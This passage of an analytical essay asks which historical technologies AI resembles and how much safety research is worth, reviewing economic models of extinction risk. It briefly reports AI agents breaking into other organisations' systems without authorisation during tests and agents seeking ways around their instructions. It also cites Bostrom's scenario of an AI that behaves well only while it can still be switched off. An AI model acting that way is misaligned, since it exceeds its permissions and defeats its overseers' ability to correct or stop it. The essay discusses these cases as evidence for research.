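Even if early research is difficult, waiting may be worse. Ord uses the Manhattan Project to argue that researchers have to work on safety while others are making AI more powerful. Some people have suggested that developers should instead leave safety until just before AI reaches general intelligence, when they will understand it better. But the project's laboratory at Los Alamos was extremely secret, and Soviet spies still obtained key ideas within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. If an AI developer's ideas leaked as quickly, its rivals would be too close behind for it to stop and work on safety.

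He raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it could recruit from large communist movements in the West. But he thinks spying will probably remain effective.

Ord's dates also suggest that the leader in AI might have more time than he suggests. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, even though spying is often said to have saved it one or two years. It knew how to build a bomb but still needed uranium and factories. The gap for the hydrogen bomb was one to three years, depending on which Soviet test we count. A rival that steals an idea about AI would likewise need enough computer chips to use it. But AI could be worse than the bomb in one respect, because someone who copies the files of a finished model does not have to repeat the work of making it.

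So Ord gives a good reason not to count on a long pause late in the development of AI, but this does not resolve Garfinkel's doubt about how much anyone can achieve early on. There may be too little knowledge for useful safety research at first and too little time for it later.

### When accidents cannot teach

In most of the earlier cases, people could wait for accidents and learn from them. This works only while society can survive them. Even a small risk of destruction in each accident adds up over many accidents, as the yearly risk at a nuclear plant does over time. If each of the 233 steamboat explosions up to 1848 had carried a one in a thousand risk of destroying the country, the United States would have had about a 21 per cent chance of not surviving to pass the law of 1852. At one in a hundred, the chance would have been about 90 per cent. These risks are hypothetical, but the calculation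 shows why a method that worked for boilers might be unacceptable for a more dangerous technology.

Grace points out that people can sometimes learn without a disaster by measuring something closely connected with it. For example, we might fear that climate change will stop the ocean current that warms Europe. If we know that the risk depends on carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, we can measure carbon dioxide to check whether our efforts are working, even if the current never stops. In 2015 she found no strong examples of such a measure for recombinant DNA or AI.

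Garfinkel expects some warning of AI's dangers. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), he says that if AI improves gradually, less powerful systems will fail in minor ways before anyone depends on systems whose failures would be catastrophic. Gradual change also gives institutions time to prepare, though he admits they may not use it well, as with climate change.

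The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to doubt this in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system whose goals conflict with its makers' might behave well while they can still switch it off, and stop doing so once they can't. The minor failures that should have served as a warning would then never occur. Garfinkel and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about whether the worst failures have smaller versions with the same cause. Boiler explosions did, since low water in a boiler could destroy a small boat as easily as a large one, but that doesn't show whether AI failures will.

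### What has changed since 2018

When Garfinkel gave his talk, people worried about AI accidents had to rely largely on abstract arguments. They can now study failures in working systems. In August 2026, for example, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published a study of AI systems that do alignment research. Some failures have also extended beyond the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had got into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests.

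These incidents weaken Garfinkel's objection for one kind of harm. Engineers trying to stop AI agents from going where they are not allowed have failures to examine, as the Franklin Institute did when it studied boilers. They can try a remedy and see whether the failures become rarer. The frequency of such failures in tests could also be the sort of measure Grace was looking for, provided it falls because systems have become safer and not because they have become better at passing tests.

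The incidents also fit Garfinkel's expectation that small failures would come first. That is some evidence for a gradual path, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, because some serious failures may still have no small version. Remedies that work on today's systems also may not work on much more capable ones. The designers of Castle Bravo had earlier bombs to learn from and still badly misjudged its yield.

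The objection is stronger for lost livelihoods. Economists can measure what AI has done to jobs so far, but the best way to help translators or clerks depends on what later systems can do and what new work appears. Planning for them is still partly like planning for weavers before the power loom. General measures, such as better support for anyone who loses a job, are safer than retraining people for occupations that may not last.

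The argument from neglect is weaker than it was. Far more than a hundred people now work on AI safety, and the large AI companies employ many of them. A particular problem may still be neglected, but a funder would have to check that instead of assuming the whole field is neglected.

Garfinkel's main point is that a technology can be important without giving people leverage over its effects, and this doesn't depend on how many people work in the field or how capable AI has become. Someone who asks for money because AI will be as important as steam still has to name a problem that researchers can make progress on now. Recent evidence makes it easier to name one involving accidents, but does little to show that the work would have a foreseeable effect on the distant future, which is Garfinkel's higher standard. It was worthwhile for Percival to judge that children should not work all night,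 but he could not have known what difference this would make to anyone in 2026.

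## Which past technology does AI resemble, and what research does each comparison support?

Someone who accepts premise 2 of the disorder argument, that AI resembles past technologies in the respects that matter, still has to say which technologies. Some people compare AI with electricity, some with nuclear weapons, and some think nothing since the Industrial Revolution is comparable. These groups would fund different research. Part of their disagreement is about things we can now measure, such as how quickly AI is improving and how many firms use it.

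### Electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for the comparison with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They don't use it to mean minor, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

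Some people who compare AI to electricity expect AI's largest effects to take decades. Before a new AI method changes the economy, companies have to build products with it, people have to start using them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. A better method does little to speed up the later steps. After Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, nearly 40 years passed before the gains from electricity showed up in productivity statistics.

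Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness.

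Narayanan and Kapoor think harm comes mostly from how people use AI, so they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and limit harm. They want more research on risks, early warning systems and stronger defences for likely targets. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. People often propose it because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits would concentrate power in a few companies and could fail after a single leak.

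"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk. This means that the true risk may be zero, and that we could find out through research whether it is. Astronomers faced similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved it. Our uncertainty about misalignment is a reason to fund some alignment research, but that reason doesn't depend on the history of electricity.

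In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objects that a technology on the scale of electricity still seems "pretty abnormal", but this is mostly a dispute about wording. The journalist Derek Thompson has a more serious objection. He accepts that AI will change jobs slowly but fears that it will soon become dangerous in many fields, because it develops abilities that even its makers did not expect.

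Narayanan and Kapoor answer him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but argue that the danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. But for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids still have weak defences.

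This is a reasonable reply, but it no longer depends on the comparison with electricity. The slow spread of electric motors is evidence about how fast employers will reorganise work, but not about how fast a criminal will try a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

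Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument rests partly on the claim that AI will not become much more capable than people using AI. For example, they predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit of persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly, so such a test does not show that AI can talk anyone into something dangerous. That is fair, but a gap this large makes it hard to believe that the canvassers were close to the limit.

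### Nuclear weapons

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that comparing AI to electricity, software or the printing press leaves out the danger to national security. They find nuclear, chemical and biological technologies "a more productive analogy", because AI too will add to a nation's power and could cause mass destruction. They worry about rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control.

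*Superintelligence Strategy* borrows much of its approach from the Cold War. A country that tried to dominate others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking it or attacking its data centres. That threat might deter it from trying, and the paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, the paper recommends that governments track advanced computer chips as they track uranium, and that developers guard the files that make up their models.

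Narayanan and Kapoor object that controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and a rival country can match the best models within months.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that chips are to AI what uranium is to nuclear weapons. I think they are half right. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of chips, and much of the world's production depends on Taiwan. But a thief can copy a finished model. The nuclear comparison therefore gives some support for controlling who can train powerful models, but very little for trying to contain a model that has leaked. Controls might still provide a few months' delay, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that defenders could use the time to prepare.

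For accidents with civilian AI, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a comparison with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, because a country with careless reactors mostly endangers itself, and accidents turned the public in many countries against the industry. This comparison also has a weakness, since the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 harmed more than just the companies testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, while it is a large part of what worries Hendrycks and colleagues, so the two sides are partly forecasting different things.

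Ding and Dafoe object that nuclear weapons are too narrow a technology to compare with AI. Electricity changed armed forces over several decades and through many uses, from searchlights to submarines, and it most helped countries with strong electrical industries. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904. But it did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930, and its armed forces could not take full advantage of the technology. If AI is similar, a country will draw military strength from thousands of firms and engineers, and its rivals could not remove that strength by sabotaging one project.

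Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to accelerate all other military research, so its effects would be both broad and sudden. Whether it could do so depends on its capabilities, which we cannot learn from the history of the bomb or the dynamo.

Even if the nuclear comparison is right, most of the research it supports is on subjects such as espionage, treaties, supply chains and the law, rather than on making AI models behave. Hendrycks and colleagues separate technical problems, which have a clear test of success, from "wicked" ones, in which the goal is unclear and each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Adding a feature to a chip that reports its location is a technical problem. Getting many countries to enforce export controls is a wicked problem, and so is deciding which act by a rival should trigger sabotage. They include alignment research in their list of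 work to be done, but conclude that managing AI risk "is not primarily a technical challenge".

### No close precedent

If AI came to replace human labour in most domains, the closest precedents would be the agricultural and industrial revolutions, as Garfinkel argues. They are precedents for the size of the change but not its cause, since farms and factories still needed a great many workers.

This difference matters for wages. So far new technologies have kept creating work for people, and Kishtainy considers whether AI could end that. If machines could improve themselves and do each new task as soon as it appeared, people who lost their jobs might have no other work to move to. Kishtainy doubts that this is near. The economist William Nordhaus tested whether the economy was approaching this point and found most of the conditions far from met. Much work is also physical, such as cutting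 hair or looking after small children.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more time telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. Something similar happened in factories, where many workers now monitor machines instead of making things by hand. Jobs also involve more than their main task. Karen Levy describes how truck drivers inspect and repair their vehicles, secure their loads, deal with paperwork and talk to customers, and software that can drive on a motorway does none of this.

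This makes a gradual change more likely, but it does not show that the change would stop short of replacing people. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. A system capable of that could presumably also check the work of other systems, so people who supervise AI could be replaced too.

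Others deny that AI could be so different from everything before it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, writes that history has no example of a singularity, by which he means a break after which familiar laws and institutions stop working. He finds that societies absorbed writing, printing, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492), industrialisation, nuclear weapons and the internet. He expects AI's typical effects to be governable too, though he thinks the worst possible ones might not be.

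His list is less reassuring than it looks, because the Columbian Exchange killed a large part of the population of the Americas, and the Aztec state did not absorb it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same episode to argue the opposite, that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm the others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Whether a shock was "absorbed" depends on which society we ask about. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026) is by writers who have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe and have found that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. Their experience is useful, but it comes from a different subject, and one exception could matter more than all the cases that fit the pattern.

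Much depends on whether AI systems will take over AI research and so improve themselves faster and faster. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, considers this the main point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system cannot overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. A smarter model would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial, for example. But they admit they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens, and Narayanan now says their framework holds "unless and until" it does.

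The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that AI able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year.

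People who think AI has no precedent can still say what would change their minds. Makrehchi suggests watching whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight, whether inspections and incident reports reduce harm, and whether labour markets and the law adapt within years or fall behind within months. Research that measures these things would be useful whichever comparison is best.

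### How fast AI improves and how fast it spreads

The organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can do. It finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, and then works out the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimated that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Over a year the two rates give very different results:

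2^(365/89) ≈ 17 and 2^(365/196) ≈ 3.6

These figures have become less certain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks models can complete 80 per cent of the time doubles every 4.2 months, or grows roughly sevenfold in a year. That month METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Models have clearly improved very quickly, but METR can no longer use its current tasks to measure how quickly the best ones are improving.

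Firms have been much slower to use AI. About 18 per cent of businesses in a US Census Bureau survey were using it in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026, according to figures cited that August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that growth rate, the share would take more than two years to double. The measure is also generous, because it counts firms that use AI only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

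Both trends can be real at once, partly because most employers need a system that succeeds more than half the time. Suppose a job has five steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A system that gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, completes the job about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it about 95 per cent of the time. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) says that the reliability of today's AI agents lags far behind their abilities. The driverless taxi company Waymo needed more than a decade to make its cars dependable enough for the public, but by June 2026 they had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than people have on the same roads.

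Speeding up one part of a job also does little to speed up the rest. If AI does instantly what used to take 30 per cent of the time on a project, the other 70 per cent remains, so the project goes at most about 1.4 times as fast. A lawyer who can draft a filing in a minute still has to wait for the hearing. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI seldom speeds up the bottleneck, because earlier technology has already made the easy improvements and regulation often protects the bottlenecks that remain.

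Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example of how hard it is to predict AI's social effects from its abilities. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what AI would be like each year up to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong in direction, as he has acknowledged.

On the whole, the adoption figures support the comparison with electricity as a forecast about work in general, but they don't rule out serious job losses in particular trades. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that copywriters and translators had already lost substantial numbers of jobs by 2025, and a national average can hide such losses, as British wage figures hid those of the weavers. The figures are also weak evidence about misuse, because a few attackers can do great harm without appearing in any survey of firms.

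### Which research for which harm

| Harm | Historical evidence | Research that could reduce it | What we need to know besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | Good evidence that workers in particular trades can lose badly | Income support, retraining, AI that creates work for people | Which jobs AI will take over, and how quickly |
| Misuse | Early computer attacks, and the spread of nuclear weapons | Repairing software, screening orders for dangerous materials, tracking chips | Whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability |
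| Systems acting against instructions | Accidents in complex systems, but no earlier machines that could make plans of their own | Alignment, monitoring, limits on what a system may do | How often systems fail now, and whether remedies will work on more capable ones |

The historical evidence is strongest for lost wages, which technical research on AI models would do least to address. If someone in 1810 had paid for research to make looms more reliable, mill owners would have bought more of them and weavers would probably have lost their trade sooner. Alignment research could have a similar effect. Employers hold back from replacing workers partly because AI systems make mistakes and do things nobody asked for, so a system that reliably followed instructions could more easily replace a clerk. Skorburg fears something similar, because he expects that making AI reliable will involve rebuilding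 human work around it.

Comparisons that focus on lost wages support research on institutions instead. Makrehchi's proposals include rapid retraining and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Researchers could test which of these schemes work and for whom, especially for people already in the trade, who did worst when AT&T replaced its telephone operators. Kishtainy also reports a proposal for technical research to develop AI that increases the demand for labour, for instance by helping teachers and health workers give each person individual attention. Such research would change what companies build without making AI systems more obedient.

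Misuse calls for better defences, some of which must be outside the model. Nothing available to the model shows whether a requested persuasive email is for an advertisement or a fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on safer browsers, staff training and filters that catch suspicious messages. Against biological weapons, they recommend better checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Hendrycks and colleagues cite such checks as a model for how AI companies should vet their own customers. They also put more trust in training models to refuse harmful requests, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think refusals deter casual wrongdoers but are too easy for determined ones to get round.

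Alignment research addresses systems that act against instructions, so the case for it has to rest mainly on evidence about such systems. In tests, AI agents have looked for ways around their instructions, which looms and bombs never did, despite the harm they caused. This is much better evidence for technical research than riots over threshing machines, and someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did can accept it. After the incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that alignment alone would not be enough, and called for investment in other safeguards, including research. They had earlier suggested giving each system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and using simpler, more dependable programs to monitor it. Engineers can work on all of these without first solving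 alignment.

A funder who cannot decide between the comparisons can support work that is useful under all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and defences against known risks, and hope that people who fear superintelligence will agree these are useful. Other choices depend on the comparison. If AI is like electricity, letting everyone download powerful models spreads the means of defence and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. If it is more like a nuclear weapon, the same policy gives terrorists access to it, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such policies cautiously for now, while preparing to change course.

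## How much spending on safety research can the argument justify?

Premise 5 of the disorder argument claims that safety research is worth its cost and that it would not happen anyway. Economists have recently tried to assess the first claim for human extinction, the worst outcome people fear from AI. Their estimates of what safety research is worth are enormous, and they depend very little on the history of technology.

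### The price of a 1 per cent risk

American agencies will spend about $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die.

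In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI. He supposes that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Avoiding that risk is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each American. This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but each person stands to lose the rest of their life, perhaps forty years or more. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, people could spread the payment over that time, at 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. Jones counts only people alive now, so his argument does not depend on caring about future generations.

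The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but research might remove only a little of that risk. The calculation also treats extinction as the sum of many separate deaths. The economist Judith Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest much more in reducing the risk, but doubts that people value preventing extinction this way. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), she looks at what the United States pays to protect itself from asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

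By her rough estimate, the American programme to find and deflect asteroids has halved a risk of about 2.4 in a million a year. Over ten years, that prevents about 4,000 expected American deaths for some $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per death. Jones's method would put the value of preventing each death at $7.5 million. The gap may exist because people really mind extinction less than the sum of the deaths, or because they find very small probabilities hard to judge. If the second explanation is right, the low spending on asteroids is a mistake, and we shouldn't use it to decide what to spend on AI.

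### Covid-19 as a precedent

Jones introduces his argument with an analogy to the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by working, travelling and shopping less in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

Jones says he does not want to dwell on the comparison, which has many limitations. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. His earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent and found that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid all the deaths. By that standard, a loss of 4 per cent was easy to justify. The loss was about $840 billion at the time, so if a life is valued at $10 million, it was justified if it prevented at least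 84,000 deaths.

As a precedent for research, the comparison fails Bartha's first condition, because the sacrifice in 2020 saved lives by keeping people at home, where they infected fewer others, rather than through research. The 4 per cent measures the cost of staying at home, and the closest equivalent for AI would be to slow its development or use. The work on vaccines was the part of the pandemic response that most resembled safety research. Operation Warp Speed, the American government's vaccine programme, had a budget of about $18 billion by late 2020, or less than 0.1 per cent of GDP, including the purchase of doses.

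The two cases also differ in who benefits. Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home protected themselves more than they protected others, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI from killing everyone cannot limit the benefit to its own citizens. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that Covid was clearly killing people and the cost of responding was well defined. He considers the danger from AI more speculative, and finds it less clear what the money would buy. He suggests climate change as another benchmark, and puts American spending on preventing it at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent, presumably of GDP.

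The pandemic shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a danger they can see, but it gives no reason to expect that spending 4 per cent of GDP on safety research would make AI safer.

### Jones's model

To find out how much to spend, Jones needs to know how far spending lowers the risk. He assumes that it follows this curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. If the harm were unavoidable in the strong sense, φ would be zero and any spending would be wasted. As a baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 per cent, that half of it is removable, and that the danger arrives in ten years. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which would lower the risk to 0.75 per cent.

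People should then spend until the last dollar is worth as much in safety as it would have been in consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the value of a little more consumption now. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much a little more spending lowers the risk, V is the value of the rest of one's life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. With the baseline figures, Jones finds a best budget of 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the best budget is 8.3 per cent.

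Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs, and zero in 33.1 per cent, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches, puts 1 per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

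The 65 per cent depends on ranges that Jones chose without data on how likely AI is to kill everyone or how well research prevents it, so it is not the probability that such spending is justified.

A more basic problem is that the results don't fit Jones's own figures for what safety is worth. He values removing all of the removable risk at about 60 per cent of one year's GDP. The baseline budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, or 158 per cent of one year's GDP in total. It removes two thirds of the removable risk, which on his valuation is worth about 40 per cent of one year's GDP, so the cost is about four times the benefit.

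The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of income, so safety looks about ten times cheaper than it is. Jones used the same formula and baseline in slides he presented in August 2025. If we put both quantities in the same units and change nothing else, the best budget in the baseline case is zero. A rough calculation using the corrected units and values drawn from the same ranges suggests that some spending would be worthwhile in about one run in six, instead of two in three.

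This does not mean safety research is a waste of money. The baseline is very pessimistic about research, since removing a quarter of the risk costs about $30 trillion under its assumptions. Its curve also makes the first billion dollars hardly more productive than the hundredth billion, although researchers with little money can start with the most promising problems.

Jones offers a simpler estimate that avoids the curve. If s is the share of income spent on safety, then at the best budget:

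s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of life)

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01. The risk is 1 per cent, and a life is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption, so the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent. If people spend for ten years, the same correction of units reduces this to about 0.18 per cent a year, or about $54 billion with a GDP of $30 trillion. That is comparable to a more modest figure in Jones's slides, $100 billion, which he calls "straightforward to justify". Both figures depend on his guess about effectiveness.

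### Growiec and Prettner's higher figures

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner go further than Jones in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), p(doom) being the informal name for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. They consider an AI that takes over the most important decisions and might make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. Extinction would then destroy a future far richer than the present, so avoiding it is worth more.

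In the paper's model, a planner who cared about everyone would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If the danger cannot be removed, the planner may prefer not to build the AI, and in the main case would accept a risk of at most 0.28 per cent.

That limit is extremely sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula for the benefit of consuming C:

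u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

The higher θ is, the less a rich person gains from becoming richer. The planner accepts a risk of 45 per cent when θ is 1 (where the formula becomes a logarithm), 0.28 per cent when it is 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent when it is 2. All three values are within the range Growiec and Prettner consider reasonable, yet the tolerable risk varies by a factor of about 40,000.

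They argue that even someone who thinks the danger is tiny should pay a great deal. Their example is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.01 per cent. They calculate that on his view the planner would still give up at least 10 per cent of consumption. But this calculation starts at the moment an AI takes over, and assumes a risk of about 2 per cent from then on. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, the total risk is below 0.01 per cent mainly because a takeover is so unlikely, so someone who agreed with him would pay far less today.

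These percentages have the same limitation as Jones's $100,000 when used to estimate a research budget. They are what it would be worth paying for a guarantee of safety, which no researcher can provide. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in safety research, but their model does not estimate how much such research would improve safety.

### Break-even calculations

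Instead of looking for the best budget, a funder can ask how much a piece of research would have to achieve to pay for itself. The figures that follow are illustrations and not estimates. For a risk of death, the value of research is:

value = people × value of a life × risk × fraction of the risk removed

There are about 340 million Americans. If they all face a 1 per cent risk of death and research removes one hundredth of that risk, the benefit is $1,000 a person, or $340 billion in total.

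| Harm to the United States | Worth of removing one hundredth | Worth of removing one ten-thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent risk that everyone dies | $340 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 0.01 per cent risk that everyone dies | $3.4 billion | $34 million |
| Loss of 1 per cent of a $30 trillion GDP for ten years | $30 billion | $300 million |

These are totals, not yearly sums, and they leave out other countries and future generations. They allow a simple test of Jones's main claim. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $3 trillion, so to break even it would have to remove about 9 per cent of a 1 per cent risk, but on his baseline assumptions it would remove about 3 per cent.

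The last row is about ordinary disorder, the kind historians can study. GDP is a poor measure of it because Britain's output kept growing while the handloom weavers were ruined. We could count lost wages instead. Suppose that 2 per cent of America's 160 million or so workers each lost half of a $60,000 wage for ten years. They would lose $960 billion in total, and research into retraining or wage insurance that prevented one hundredth of the loss would be worth nearly $10 billion. Part of the workers' loss would be a gain to other people, as when cloth became cheaper in the weavers' time, so a funder who looked only at national totals would put the benefit lower.

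History supplies some of the numbers in these calculations but not the one that matters most.

| Input | What history supplies |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone | Nothing, since no earlier technology has done so |
| Value of a life | Nothing; it comes from what people and governments pay now |
| Losses during a transition | Some evidence, mostly about particular trades |
| Share of the harm that research removes | A little; harm often fell, but laws and better engineering helped |
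| Whether somebody else would have paid | Evidence in a few cases, such as the Franklin Institute's experiments |

On the chance of extinction, Growiec and Prettner write that there are "no historical precedents or even close analogies". Jones relies on expert opinion. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and he uses 1 per cent to be cautious. Lashkari warns that framing and overconfidence can bias such answers, and quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already feared extinction. If the chance is 0.01 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the research is worth a hundredth as much, and analogies such as the steam engine don't help us choose between the two figures.

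### What funders spend now

Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on AI safety research. In a forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) puts worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, but gives no source and used AI to help write the post. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about $50 million for work on catastrophic risks in 2020.

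Figures for individual funders are more reliable. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on threats to humanity's future, gave away about $34 million in 2025, including about $29 million (86 per cent) to AI organisations. The split is approximate because the post's author sorted 89 recipients by looking at their websites. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. It also reports that in 2026 Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million.

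Funders sometimes pay for the same projects or pass money through one another, so adding these sums may count some of it twice. The sums also leave out governments and AI companies, and the companies' safety teams may well cost more than all the grants. Still, the grants seem to total hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For comparison, Lashkari puts investment in AI at about 1 per cent of American GDP, or roughly $300 billion.

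If outside funders spent $500 million a year for ten years, the $5 billion would pay for itself by removing one part in 6,800 of a 1 per cent risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent needs only slight confidence in the research to support the present level of funding, and not much more to support several times as much. For someone who puts the risk at 0.01 per cent, the research would have to remove one part in 68, which is a lot to expect of a young field.

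### Whether companies would pay anyway

The second half of premise 5 is that the research would not happen without the funder. If a $100 million grant leads AI companies to cut $60 million from their own safety budgets, the grant adds only $40 million of research, and the break-even figures should use the smaller amount.

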